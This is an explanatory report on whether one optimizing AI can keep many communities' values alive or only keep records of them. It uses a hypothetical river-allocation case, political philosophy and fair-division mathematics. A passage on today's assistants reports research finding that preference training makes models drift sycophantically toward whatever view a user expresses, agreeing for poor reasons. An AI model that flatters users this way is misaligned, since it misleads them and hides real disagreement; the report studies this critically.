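# Can a single optimizing system keep many value systems alive, or only keep records of them?

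## Values in use and values on record

A value system is a connected set of ideas, held by a community or tradition, about what matters and how to act. Some value systems guide people's lives today, while others survive only in descriptions. The Icelandic sagas, for example, show how a medieval farmer weighed a killing against a payment of silver, but Icelandic courts no longer settle cases that way. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one powerful AI system might some day coordinate decisions for many communities at once. It could hold a detailed account of every community's values even if those values no longer affected what happens.

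### A river and three communities

In a hypothetical case, a single AI allocates the water of a dammed river among a city of 300,000 people, a farming district of 40,000, and a settlement of 2,000 in a gorge downstream. The people of the gorge treat the river as an ancestor. They object to diversions that leave the riverbed dry in spring because they see them as injuries to a relative.

In one version of the case, the objection changes some allocations. In most springs the AI leaves enough water for the river to reach the gorge, and the farmers plant later than they would like. In a severe drought the AI supplies the city's drinking water first, and the river doesn't reach the gorge.

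In the other version, the AI describes the belief perfectly. It can recite the river's genealogy, explain why people greet the water before crossing it, and correct an anthropologist's mistake. But it allocates the water as if nobody held the belief. If an engineer deleted everything the AI had stored about the ancestor, the gates would open and close at the same hours. The 2,000 people still get drinking water, because the AI counts them as consumers.

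The case suggests a working test: a value system is living if people hold it and pass it on (transmission), they can revise it (revision), and removing it would change at least some decisions (active influence). This test is the report's own, not a standard definition. A recorded value system, by contrast, survives as text, data or a model's description, but has no holders whose use of it changes decisions.

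A value system can pass one part of the test and fail another. Suppose the founders of the water scheme wrote a minimum spring flow into its charter out of respect for the ancestor, and three generations later nobody in the gorge believes in the ancestor. The AI still obeys the charter, so the old belief has active influence but no living holders. Or suppose the AI works from an account the elders gave thirty years ago. The community has since debated the matter and concluded that an ancestor would gladly give up some water for a clinic, but the AI still refuses the clinic its water. People hold the belief, teach it, and see it enforced, but they can no longer revise the version the AI uses to allocate water.

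When the AI only describes the belief, the failure is limited to decisions about water, which the belief does not influence. The people of the gorge may go on teaching their children about the ancestor and arguing over what it is owed, and the belief may still affect whom they marry or when they fish. So any claim that a belief has active influence has to specify which decisions it influences. Whether a belief about a river can stay healthy for long while it has no effect on the river is an empirical question that can't be answered from this case.

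The removal test also has limits. In a wet year the river reaches the gorge whatever anyone believes, so an observer can learn much only from spring seasons when water is short. If the city's anglers want the same spring flow, deleting the ancestor belief changes nothing, even though the belief alone would have secured the water. And because the test requires a change in only "some decisions", an allocator that released a trivial amount of water to the gorge once in ten years because of the belief would pass.

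### Berlin's value pluralism

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, an essay that began as a lecture in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values that nobody can reduce to one scale. His view is the classic reason to doubt that we can solve the problem by giving the ancestor a number and letting the AI weigh it against crops and taps.

Berlin's argument starts from commonplaces. Equality, efficient organization and social justice each leave room for only a modest amount of individual liberty. Justice conflicts with generosity, and public loyalties conflict with private ones. Berlin thought it a short step from these examples to the general claim that not all good things are compatible. Someone who believes that all values can finally be reconciled has to reply that the conflicts disappear at some higher level, and Berlin asked what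 could support that reply. Without a guarantee in advance of all experience, people have only ordinary observation to go on, and they observe that they must choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", realizing some by sacrificing others. He concluded that no single formula could harmonize all human ends.

To say that values are incompatible is to say that nobody can have all of them in full. This is no difficulty for an optimizer, which is designed to divide scarce water among rival uses. The claim that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them, is a problem for the river AI because it needs that unit before it can start. Berlin wrote that to grade all values on one scale is to treat moral decision as "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". His evidence is better for incompatibility than for incommensurability.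 Everyday experience shows that people make painful trade-offs, but it doesn't rule out a common scale behind them, so it can't justify his description of the belief in a single formula as "demonstrably false".

Value pluralism is a claim about values, and it could be true or false whether or not communities differ. If the farmers were right about rivers and the gorge community wrong, the two communities would still differ. Conversely, someone who lived alone could be torn between mercy and justice even if no other culture existed. In politics, "pluralism" also means the coexistence of communities that live by different values, which adds to the confusion. Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007) reproduces a passage in which Berlin denies being a relativist, someone who sees the choice between kindness and concentration camps as a matter of taste, like taking milk in coffee. He held that a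 person can pursue many values while remaining recognizably human, but only a finite number, perhaps 26, 74 or 122.

Critics have doubted that this position is stable. *The One and the Many*, in First Things, objects that if people must simply choose among several true moralities, it is unclear what calling them all true means, unless it means true for you and true for me, which is relativism again. Berlin's finite list partly answers this by ruling some things out, but it gives no method for choosing among what remains.

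The question about the river arises whether or not Berlin was right. If he was wrong and a common scale exists, an AI could in principle weigh the ancestor correctly, and one could still ask whether it does. If he was right, no measurement settles the ancestor's weight, so it matters a good deal who chooses it. Berlin also gave a reason to care about revision in particular. He warned that any fixed standard will eventually meet an unforeseen human development that it does not fit, and that its keepers will then be tempted to force society to fit the standard. The clinic in the gorge is a small example.

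### What makes a system single

A single optimizing system is one decision-maker, here usually an AI, that picks whatever scores best on one overall objective. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes an objective function as the mathematical specification of what a system should optimize or achieve. An objective function can include many values. The river AI might score drinking water, crops, electricity and an unbroken spring flow, and it would still be a single optimizing system because it combines them into one score and chooses the highest-scoring allocation.

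"Single" can mean several things, and people often run them together:

- **One model.** The same trained network runs everywhere. Yet each of the three communities could run its own copy, under its own instructions, and the copies could bargain over the water. That would be one model and three decision-makers, though all three might share the same blind spots.
- **One company's models.** These differ in size and date, but they may share training data, human raters and written guidelines, so their leanings are likely to be similar. Nothing follows about who decides.
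- **One authority over many models.** A river authority could buy its forecasts from one company and its crop estimates from another, and give each community an AI adviser of its own. If the authority then settles every allocation by its own objective, the whole arrangement is a single optimizing system, however many models it contains.

The important factor is therefore how many objectives have final authority. The hard case for the people of the gorge is when a single objective decides everything and they have no way around it, whether it is implemented in one model or fifty.

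LaCroix identifies three separate ways such an arrangement can go wrong, borrowing from economics the relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. First, the objective may miss what the principals want. The river AI might count litres delivered and have no term for a dry riverbed. Second, some parties may have less information than others, so that the gorge's side cannot find out why it lost. Third, there may be several principals who want different things. Fixing one problem does not fix the others, so an AI could perform almost perfectly, in full public view, and still serve the city at the expense of the gorge. LaCroix concludes that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, is mainly a problem of governance, in which people have to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides.

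*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one institutional or moral chokepoint. Berlin had already credited the French liberal Benjamin Constant with seeing that the danger lies more in how much authority anyone holds than in who holds it. On that view, transferring the river AI's controls from the city's engineers to the elders of the gorge would not remove the danger. But Berlin also observed that people who fought for freedom have commonly fought to be governed by themselves or their representatives, even sternly. A generous allocation from above does not meet that demand, which is one reason to look at procedural standing, the power of affected people to contest or veto decisions and not only to supply data.

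### How far today's assistants resemble the river AI

The most familiar AI systems are assistants built on language models, and their training explains a good deal about how they handle values. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. By the end, it can continue almost any kind of writing, including accounts of almost any moral tradition that has left enough text behind. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer by how much people would probably approve of it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some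 developers add other methods, such as having the model criticize its own answers against a list of written principles. As Laukkonen and colleagues point out, preference training is not tied to any particular value system. The values come from the raters and from whoever writes their instructions.

A modern assistant does contain something like a single objective, but the reward model scores answers one conversation at a time. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this makes answers look varied across the whole population, while each user mostly gets their own view back. Raters tend to like agreement, so the reward model learns to favour it, and the assistant drifts towards whatever view the user has just expressed. They illustrate this with a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, in which readiness to agree went together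 with poor reasons for changing position. They think the usual targets of pluralistic alignment (research on making AI serve differing human values) miss this problem because they cover the spread of answers a model can give, not what happens when somebody pushes back.

An assistant can tell a farmer that irrigation comes first and an hour later tell an elder that the ancestor does, without the contradiction ever coming to light. The river AI could not do this, because water that goes to the fields does not reach the gorge. It would have to disappoint someone, which an assistant that talks to people separately seldom does. The behaviour of chatbots is therefore weak evidence about how a coordinating system would treat a minority, but better evidence about what such a system would have learned of people's values, and from whom.

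Today's assistants come closer in reach. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, though this figure counts accounts and browsers more than people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that an earlier study by OpenAI researchers acknowledged that someone who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice, and that no reliable public estimate of distinct individuals exists. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's rival assistant has passed a billion monthly users, a looser measure than a weekly count. At least two companies therefore operate at this scale, and neither has final authority over a community's shared decisions, since users can ignore the advice or ask the other assistant. This gap in authority may narrow, because OpenAI used the same event to introduce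 agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, which involves making decisions.

### What would count as evidence

No AI yet has the river AI's kind of authority over many communities, so the evidence has to be indirect, and how much is needed depends on the claim. One well-documented success would show that a single system *can* keep several value systems alive. Showing that such systems *tend* to leave only records requires comparisons across many communities. Showing that they *must* do so requires an argument that covers every possible design, which would be very hard to make.

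The best evidence that a single system can keep many value systems alive would come from the dry springs. An auditor could rerun those allocations with the ancestor belief removed and find that the water went elsewhere. When the community changed its mind about the clinic, the allocations would change too, without an outsider having to approve the new doctrine. A generation later, children in the gorge would still be learning the river's genealogy and quarrelling about what it requires. That last observation takes decades, and early results would probably make the system look better than it is, because a belief can lose its young learners long before it loses its last holder.

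The pessimistic answer would gain support if the AI's descriptions of the ancestor kept improving while the reruns gave identical results. It would gain more support if fewer children learned the belief in the gorge than in similar settlements on rivers that no AI controlled. The comparison is needed because young people leave gorges for cities anyway. A high score for the AI on an examination about the ancestor would support neither side, since an AI that ignores the belief could do as well as one that acts on it.

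If the people of the gorge gave up their belief in the ancestor altogether, the outcome would be hard to classify. They may have argued it out among themselves and changed their minds. That would be a complete revision, and it is not obvious that anything would have gone wrong. Or they may have dropped the belief because in forty years it never affected where any water went. A census would show the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to know how the belief was lost, and the people best placed to explain that would no longer hold it.

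## Philosophical arguments about living and preserved values

A belief can also die while everyone still professes it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that even a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if people don't discuss it fully, frequently and fearlessly. Doctrines can stay in the mind, he wrote, "without being ever realised in the imagination, the feelings, or the understanding". His main example was the Christianity of his neighbours, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed and that a man whose cloak is taken should hand over his coat as well. Mill thought scarcely one in a thousand tested his own conduct by such rules. He said they looked to people like Mr A and Mr B to see how far to go in obeying Christ.

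Mill argued that the first followers of a creed know what it means and why they hold it because they have to defend it. Once the creed has won, or people simply inherit it, its teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post". Parents still teach such a belief, so it passes the transmission part of the three-part test. But it fails the active influence part, which counting believers would not reveal.

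Mill also thought that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from a teacher's summary. On this view, a rival outlook that survives only in a library is less useful to everyone else, because no one is left to argue for it. But Mill expected agreement to grow as knowledge grew, and he hoped teachers would find some substitute for real opponents, such as Socratic questioning, so he didn't think living dissenters were strictly irreplaceable. He also overstated the link between debate and vitality. Hardly anyone disputes that parents should feed their children, yet that belief governs what people do every day. Whether people act on a belief is a better sign that it is alive than whether they debate it.

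In *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 address, the American philosopher William James called a hypothesis live if it strikes the person who hears it as a real possibility. He took the term from electricians, who speak of live and dead wires. His example was belief in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect. This was not a real possibility to James's American audience, but an Arab would find it possible even without being one of the Mahdi's followers. Liveness is therefore a relation between an idea and a particular person. James measured it by the person's willingness to act, and it is greatest when the person is willing to act irrevocably.

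By this measure, a belief can be living for one person and not for another, a difference the three-part test leaves out. A girl in the gorge may be drawn to both her grandmother's account of the river and the hydrologist's, while a visiting anthropologist who can explain both better than she can may be drawn to neither. James's measure also differs from active influence, because the people of the gorge may be ready to act on their belief but have no say over the dam. James attributed much of what people find believable to imitation and pressure from their social circle. If he was right, a belief can lose its appeal to the young because fewer people around them hold it, even if nobody has refuted it.

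### An outlook nobody can live by

The British philosopher Bernard Williams applied the question to groups rather than individuals. In *The Truth in Relativism* (1975), he considered two systems of belief that nobody could accept at the same time. The confrontation between them is real if both are real options for some group. It is only notional if people know about both systems but at least one is not a real option for them.

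An outlook is a real option for a group if its members already hold it or could adopt it. Williams set two conditions for adopting one. The members must be able to live within the outlook in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality, which rules out large-scale self-deception. They must also be able to acknowledge the change in light of a rational comparison of the two outlooks, to the extent that such a comparison is possible. Williams gave the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai as examples of outlooks that fail.

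The law of the Icelandic sagas would fail too, even if historians knew the price in silver of every injury and how soon a dead man's brother could accept payment without shame. Medieval Iceland had no king or police to enforce a judgment, so the injured party and his allies did it themselves. A group in Reykjavik that wanted to live this way would need neighbours who feared a feud and an assembly whose sentences of outlawry everyone respected. Instead, the police would intervene after the first killing. The group could re-enact the old law, but to think they were living under it would be the kind of self-deception Williams had in mind. More description wouldn't give them the society they lack. They could still borrow from the old law, for instance by coming to prefer compensation to prison.

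Williams divides the value systems that the three-part test would simply call recorded into those that people could take up again, as they have taken up languages that no longer had native speakers, and those they could not. A value system can also move between these groups. While the river reaches the gorge in spring, a teenager there can sincerely greet the water before crossing it, but after forty dry springs there would be no water to greet. Whoever controls the circumstances can turn a real option into a notional one without arguing with anyone. Williams thought the movement was mostly one way: members of surviving traditional societies can take up some version of modern technological life, but traditional life is not a real option for most modern people, however nostalgic they feel.

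Williams drew the relativist conclusion that words of appraisal such as "true" and "right" lose their point in a purely notional confrontation. *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, describes this as an attempt to reconcile relativism with a weak cognitivism (roughly, the view that there can be some ethical knowledge), using Thomas Kuhn's idea that rival scientific theories may lack a common measure. The conclusion is hard to accept, because it still seems meaningful to say that human sacrifice was wrong, even though nobody can now live as an Aztec priest. But the distinction between real and notional options, which is what matters for the river, doesn't depend on the relativism.

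### Whether a state may keep a culture alive

No one has a duty to keep an outlook live just because it is live now. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *The Politics of Recognition* that a state may legitimately try to do so. His example was Quebec, whose laws barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any other language. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs but accepted that Quebec could require French alongside other languages.

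Taylor thought that defending such laws as a way to keep French available to anyone who wants it, as one might defend clean air, missed their purpose. Policies aimed at survival, he wrote, "actively seek to create members of the community" by trying to ensure that people in future will want to speak French. He held that a government may never infringe fundamental liberties such as free speech, due process and the practice of religion, but may restrict lesser privileges for a strong reason. He counted a shopkeeper's choice of language for a sign among these privileges, but that is his easiest case. The school law is the one that creates French speakers, and many parents would put the choice of a child's school much closer to the fundamental liberties.

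In a response to the essay published in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that the ecological idea of conserving species does not carry over to cultures. A warden can keep a colony of herons going without the herons' agreement, but a culture continues only if the people who grew up in it find it convincing enough to adopt and carry on. The state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would take away the members' "freedom to say yes or no", which they need to make the culture their own.

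Habermas supported the argument with history. Modernization crushed many ways of life among Europe's rural labourers and early industrial workers, and the urban culture of the nineteenth century kept some of its features only by transforming itself. He extended the point even to the Amish of Pennsylvania, citing the US Supreme Court's decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), but that case fits his argument poorly. The court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. It is not obvious that this leaves the children free to learn from other traditions, yet the Amish have lasted.

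Habermas thought endangered minorities may claim self-administration, public services and subsidies because their members have equal rights, whatever outsiders think the culture is worth. This brings him closer to Taylor than his remark about species suggests. He objected to Taylor's phrase about maintaining distinctness "not just now but forever", but Taylor went on to call this an aspiration, and an aspiration can fail. French could decline despite Quebec's school law. So Habermas has a good argument against guaranteeing a culture's survival, but a weaker one against the laws Taylor was defending.

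The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah questioned those laws more sharply. He noted that people who want their culture to survive want their own descendants to continue it. Nobody in Quebec would be satisfied if the government paid a group of strangers to carry on French Canadian customs on an island in the South Pacific. Wanting a culture to survive therefore means wanting particular future people to live a certain way, and those people may want to live differently. Appiah compared this to parents arranging a marriage that their daughter, a young British woman of Indian origin, resists. He argued that anyone who sides with her should also hesitate when a whole generation wants to impose a way of life on the next. But he also rejected the idea that adults could leave children alone to find their own values, because children don't begin with any and whoever raises them has to pass some on.

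### Snapshots, and what people need in order to choose

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that people who protect a culture know what they are protecting. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he adopted the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self as a mixture of many cultural sources, and he observed that real communities "do not come ready-packaged". He argued that preserving a culture often means picking a favoured snapshot of it and insisting that this version persist whatever happens around it. Doing so disables the trade, borrowing and compromise through which societies adapt, so the protectors keep some of the culture's content but lose its ability to generate a history. In a later chapter, *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework*, Waldron applied Karl Popper's criticism of nostalgia for tribal custom. He argued that people who know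 how others live have already become critical of their own customs, so trying to return to unquestioned tradition is futile and inauthentic.

This is a serious objection to any protection that fixes content. The thirty-year-old account of the ancestor that blocked a clinic in the gorge was such a snapshot, and Berlin had feared the keepers of fixed standards for similar reasons. The objection has less force against protection that leaves the content open. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished the existence of a cultural community from its character at any one time. During Quebec's Quiet Revolution in the 1960s, French Canadians threw off much of the Catholic Church's authority over schools and daily life. The character of their culture changed drastically, but the community continued to exist. A government could have protected that community's institutions without protecting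 any particular Catholic doctrine.

Chike Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, also rejects the charge of inauthenticity. He argues that people may act, even admirably, for the sake of their group's continued existence, and that preservation can be a duty when it is part of resistance to colonialism and racism. The history of a loss matters because people who gave up a ceremony to avoid jail did not reject it in Habermas's sense, and their grandchildren's wish to restore it isn't mere nostalgia.

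Another defence of living cultures starts from individual freedom. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that nobody can choose to become a surgeon in a society without surgery. Careers, friendships and marriages are dense practices, which people learn largely by taking part in them and could never fully write down. A reader can therefore know a great deal about a way of life and still not have it as an option. This is probably the best argument for caring about the difference between living and recorded values, because it identifies something even an excellent record leaves out.

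Kymlicka built a theory of minority rights on similar ground in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989). In *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, Spinner-Halev summarizes the theory as holding that most people's self-respect is tied to their cultural membership, and that they need a secure cultural context in which to make choices. Spinner-Halev adds that the self-respect argument fades in Kymlicka's later work. Kymlicka agreed with critics that the 1989 book had the flaws they identified, and said it had spliced together two projects, an inquiry into the foundations of liberalism and a theory of minority claims.

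Even if repaired, the argument would prove less than a defender of the gorge might want. Waldron accepted that every option gets its meaning from some culture, but he denied that all of a person's options must get their meaning from the same one. Someone could take her work from the city, her music from the farms and her funerals from the gorge. Taylor, by contrast, found the argument too weak. It may justify helping living people who can flourish only in a threatened culture, but it gives no reason to secure that culture for indefinite future generations, which is what French Canadians and Indigenous peoples were asking for.

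Outsiders also have a reason to care whether a value system stays alive. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their own values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. Mill demanded opponents who believe what they say. Together, these arguments give the farmers some interest in having neighbours who really regard the river as an ancestor. It is unclear how strong that interest is, since a good book about the neighbours would also allow some comparison.

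### If survival is guaranteed

Suppose a guardian guarantees that a value system survives. It pays the teachers, finds people to attend the ceremonies and recruits a new believer for each one who leaves. The holders no longer sustain the value system, since it would survive even if they stopped teaching it and arguing about it. This threatens the whole inquiry, because it suggests that any guardian strong enough to keep a value system alive would, by doing so, turn it into a maintained exhibit.

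The objection confuses what sustains a tradition with what would sustain it if that failed. If grandparents in the gorge do the teaching while a guardian stands ready with substitutes, the grandparents keep the belief alive, just as swimmers keep themselves afloat while a lifeguard watches. An unused guarantee might still do damage if people relaxed because of it, as the teachers Mill describes did once they had no opponents. Whether people would relax is an empirical question, and neither Mill nor Habermas offers a measurement.

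The lifeguard comparison fails, though, when the community wants to give up the belief. A guardian that has guaranteed the belief's survival must override the community even if every member freely decides to abandon it. Habermas's complaint therefore applies even to a guardian that never has to act, since the members may keep the belief for their own reasons, but the guardian would have overridden a decision to give it up.

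The usual reply is that a guardian can protect the conditions for transmission without guaranteeing the result. It can secure land, school hours, money and freedom from punishment, and leave the rest to the members. The two policies differ when well-informed members, under no pressure, begin to leave. A guardian protecting conditions would let the tradition end, while one guaranteeing survival would increase its control. Quebec falls somewhere between. Its voters can repeal the language laws they live under, so the laws are partly a community's way of binding itself, but they also bind outvoted dissenters and children, who have no vote.

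Appiah's remark about children complicates the reply, because schooling helps to form the person who will later say yes or no. A guardian could have every child in the gorge taught only the river's genealogy until the age of eighteen, then offer them a free choice, fairly sure they would say yes. If it instead let the riverbed dry out and provided no teachers, it could be about as sure they would say no. So the distinction between conditions and results is sound at the extremes, but in between somebody has to judge how much support is enough. *Charles Taylor and the Abandon of Survival* finds a shift in Taylor's own later thought, from defending survival to a liberalism based on political participation, in which the aim is to live rather than merely survive. That would give members a part in the judgement, which seems the right direction, though it doesn't settle what to do about children.

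### What a guardian would have to do

A ministry of culture that took these arguments seriously would look at conduct before it counted believers. It would ask whether people could still live by an outlook in the circumstances the ministry had helped create. It would let them change the outlook, mix it with others or drop it, and it would not treat the elders' version as the community's merely because the elders answered the survey. A niece who thinks the ancestor would have wanted the clinic has as much claim to the tradition as her uncle. Appiah worried that official recognition hands people a script for being a proper member of their group.

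An AI with authority over the river would owe the people of the gorge the same things, and some of the dangers would be greater. Human guardians can rarely guarantee a culture's survival, even when they promise to, because ministries run out of money and governments lose elections. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to guarantee it. The AI might also compose new prayers to the ancestor and argue the ancestor's case against the farmers more fluently than anyone in the gorge. Mill might have welcomed that as a substitute for a missing opponent. But keeping the belief alive this way would resemble Appiah's island, with software in place of the hired strangers.

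Consent would also be harder to judge. If the same AI allocates the water, tutors the children and later asks them whether they still hold the belief, it has partly shaped their answer. The people of the gorge would need a way to question the AI's account of them, and to refuse its help, without going through the AI.

They would also need water. If Williams is right, the belief stays a real option only while the river flows often enough for people to live by that belief. In a dry spring, that means less water for the farmers' fields. None of these philosophers says how much water the farmers should give up, but an AI that chooses the highest-scoring allocation has to set an amount.

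## What a single objective does to competing values

An AI that scores allocations determines how much water the gorge gets, even if nobody has thought about that amount, because it follows from how the objective is calculated. The weights are only part of that calculation, so two objectives can give the same values the same weights and still divide the river very differently.

### Adding shares and adding logarithms

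Suppose the AI has one unit of water to divide between two values, and somebody has given the first a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. Let x be the share that goes to the first value, which leaves 1 − x for the second. The obvious objective multiplies each share by its weight and adds the results:

score = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

Every increase in x raises this score, so the AI sets x to 1. The second value gets no water, even though its weight is positive. The same happens when the weights are nearly equal. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the score is 0.49 + 0.02x, and the best x is still 1.

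Now let the AI add the weighted logarithms of the shares instead:

score = 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln(1 − x)

A logarithm responds to percentage changes, so doubling a share adds the same amount to its logarithm whether the share was tiny or large. As a share approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Suppose the AI starts with shares of 0.99 and 0.01. Moving 0.09 to the second value reduces the first share by about 9% but multiplies the second by ten, which raises the score despite the second value's small weight. At 0.9 and 0.1, such moves no longer raise the score. Moving a further small amount d changes the two shares by the fractions d/0.9 and d/0.1. Multiplying these by the weights, 0.9 and 0.1, gives d in both cases, so the gain and the loss cancel. The best split is therefore 0.9 and 0.1, with each value's share equal to its weight.

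So one optimizer can support both values or only one of them, depending on the shape of its objective. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) recounts that telecommunications engineers adopted the logarithmic version, called proportional fairness, as a compromise between efficiency and fairness in dividing network capacity. Economists call it the Nash product, because maximizing the sum of the logarithms is equivalent to maximizing the product of the shares. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so the optimizer won't choose an allocation that leaves one value with nothing.

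Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organization. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) imagine that the state let each taxpayer approve several organizations. If it then added up how much money went to organizations each taxpayer approved, and maximized that sum, all the money would usually go to the organization with the most approvals. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) write in *Fair mixing* that the plain sum "ignores minority opinions entirely". Under the Nash product, if 10% of taxpayers care only about a certain set of organizations, at least 10% of the money goes to that set. Among rules that add up some function of each person's benefit, only the Nash product guarantees every like-minded group its share.

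A serious argument for the plain sum comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026). If a society's preferences among risky prospects obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then those preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who switches to logarithms of utilities has to give up one of these conditions. But a plain sum can still support several values if the benefits themselves level off. If the first litres to reach the gorge in a dry spring matter far more than later ones, the sum will send some water there. In the example, it gave everything to one value because each extra litre was worth as much as the last.

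Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider an AI that makes many decisions to maximize a weighted total of everyone's welfare. Under their assumptions, the possible effects on welfare form a flat-sided solid, and the total is always highest at a corner, where the AI settles each question entirely one way. This need not ruin a minority, because a small group that cares intensely about spring flow, and little about anything else, could lose most questions and still win that one. But the AI would need to know how intensely people care, and the usual training data contains little information about this, as the next steps in the argument show.

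### What the gorge gets

The weights in an objective matter as much as its shape. Suppose all 342,000 people in the three communities count equally, and each cares only about the share of the disputed water that goes to their own community. The table shows what each community gets under each objective. The egalitarian rule, which Aziz and colleagues also analyse, first makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on.

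| Objective | City | Farms | Gorge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of shares | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of logarithms | 87.7% | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| Egalitarian | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The logarithmic objective always gives the gorge some water, but 0.6% of the disputed water might soak into the riverbed before reaching it. If so, the allocation would satisfy a fairness theorem but fail Williams's condition that people be able to live by the belief in the ancestor. The egalitarian rule gives the gorge much more because it treats a unanimous community as a single person, which the city's 300,000 residents might reasonably resent. A designer could also use logarithms and give each community, rather than each person, an equal weight. That produces the same division into thirds, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one way of counting to the other.

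Brandl and colleagues note that the logarithmic objective also lets people gain by pretending to dislike popular projects, because the rule then treats them as badly served and moves money towards their other favourites. They cite a result that people can gain from some form of misreporting under every efficient rule except a dictatorship. An AI that learned values from what communities told it would thus give each community a motive to exaggerate its differences from its neighbours.

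### Decisions that nobody can split

The objective protects both values when the river AI can divide the water, for example by sending a tenth of it to the gorge. It fails when the choice is whether to build a dam, because x can then only be 1 or 0. Either way, one of the two logarithms is minus infinity, so both options get the same score, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

To preserve the smaller value, a designer has to find something else to divide. Aziz and colleagues mention money, shares of time, and probability. A lottery could give the smaller value a 10% chance of determining the outcome, but after the draw a single value still determines all of it. Dividing time works better if similar decisions keep coming up, because the values can alternate, but this doesn't happen automatically. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences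 for Sequential Decision Making* that if the same 51% of voters agree in every round and the most popular option always wins, that group gets its way 100% of the time.

They instead study rules that give a group of voters who agree in every round a share of the decisions roughly equal to its share of the voters. One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, assigns each decision a load shared by the voters who approve of it, and gives priority to people who have kept losing because they carry less. They tested the rules on a large collection of answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, training a separate preference model for each country and letting the models vote on new dilemmas. Where the models did not already agree, the results satisfied the countries much more evenly than one model trained on everybody's answers. However, the voters were statistical predictions of people who had answered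 an online quiz, and the decisions affected nobody.

Even good turn-taking can fail a small group, because its share has to be rounded to whole decisions. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) observe that no rule can guarantee everyone a proportional share when decisions are indivisible, and they settle for guarantees such as a fair share give or take one issue. A small group may be due only one issue, so it can end up with none. In *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024), someone who disagrees with everybody else can expect to win m/n decisions, rounded down, where m is the number of decisions and n the number of people. By the same arithmetic, the gorge, with one person in every 171, would need 171 yearly decisions to be sure of winning one. If each community counted equally, it would win every third year.

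Turn-taking also assumes that whoever loses this year can still win later, but once a dam floods the gorge, a later turn can't restore it. Even then, we can't tell much from a fair yearly share about whether children will keep learning a belief, because that depends on how traditions change over time.

### How reward training ranks answers

Unlike a dam, a language model's output can be divided among competing values. If people ask the same question a thousand times, the model can give one answer 600 times and another 400 times. Training could in principle keep several values in use, so it matters how the training objective handles disagreement.

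Standard reward learning relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer y to answer z is

e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

Training fits the scores that best predict the raters' choices. When raters hold different values, no single set of scores predicts all their choices. According to a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), training resolves the disagreement by learning a reward that ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another randomly chosen answer.

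When the scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its real one, since otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate always rises with the score, so of any two answers, the one with the higher real win rate must also have the higher score.

The Borda theorem describes reward learning under ideal conditions. It assumes that the developer knows what proportion of the population prefers each answer in every possible pair, and that each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models are trained on a limited sample of comparisons from a small group of raters, and one network produces all the scores, so adjusting one affects the others. Halpern and colleagues report that, because of this interference, the learned reward can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. They show this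 in some constructed cases, which prove that it can happen but not that it is common.

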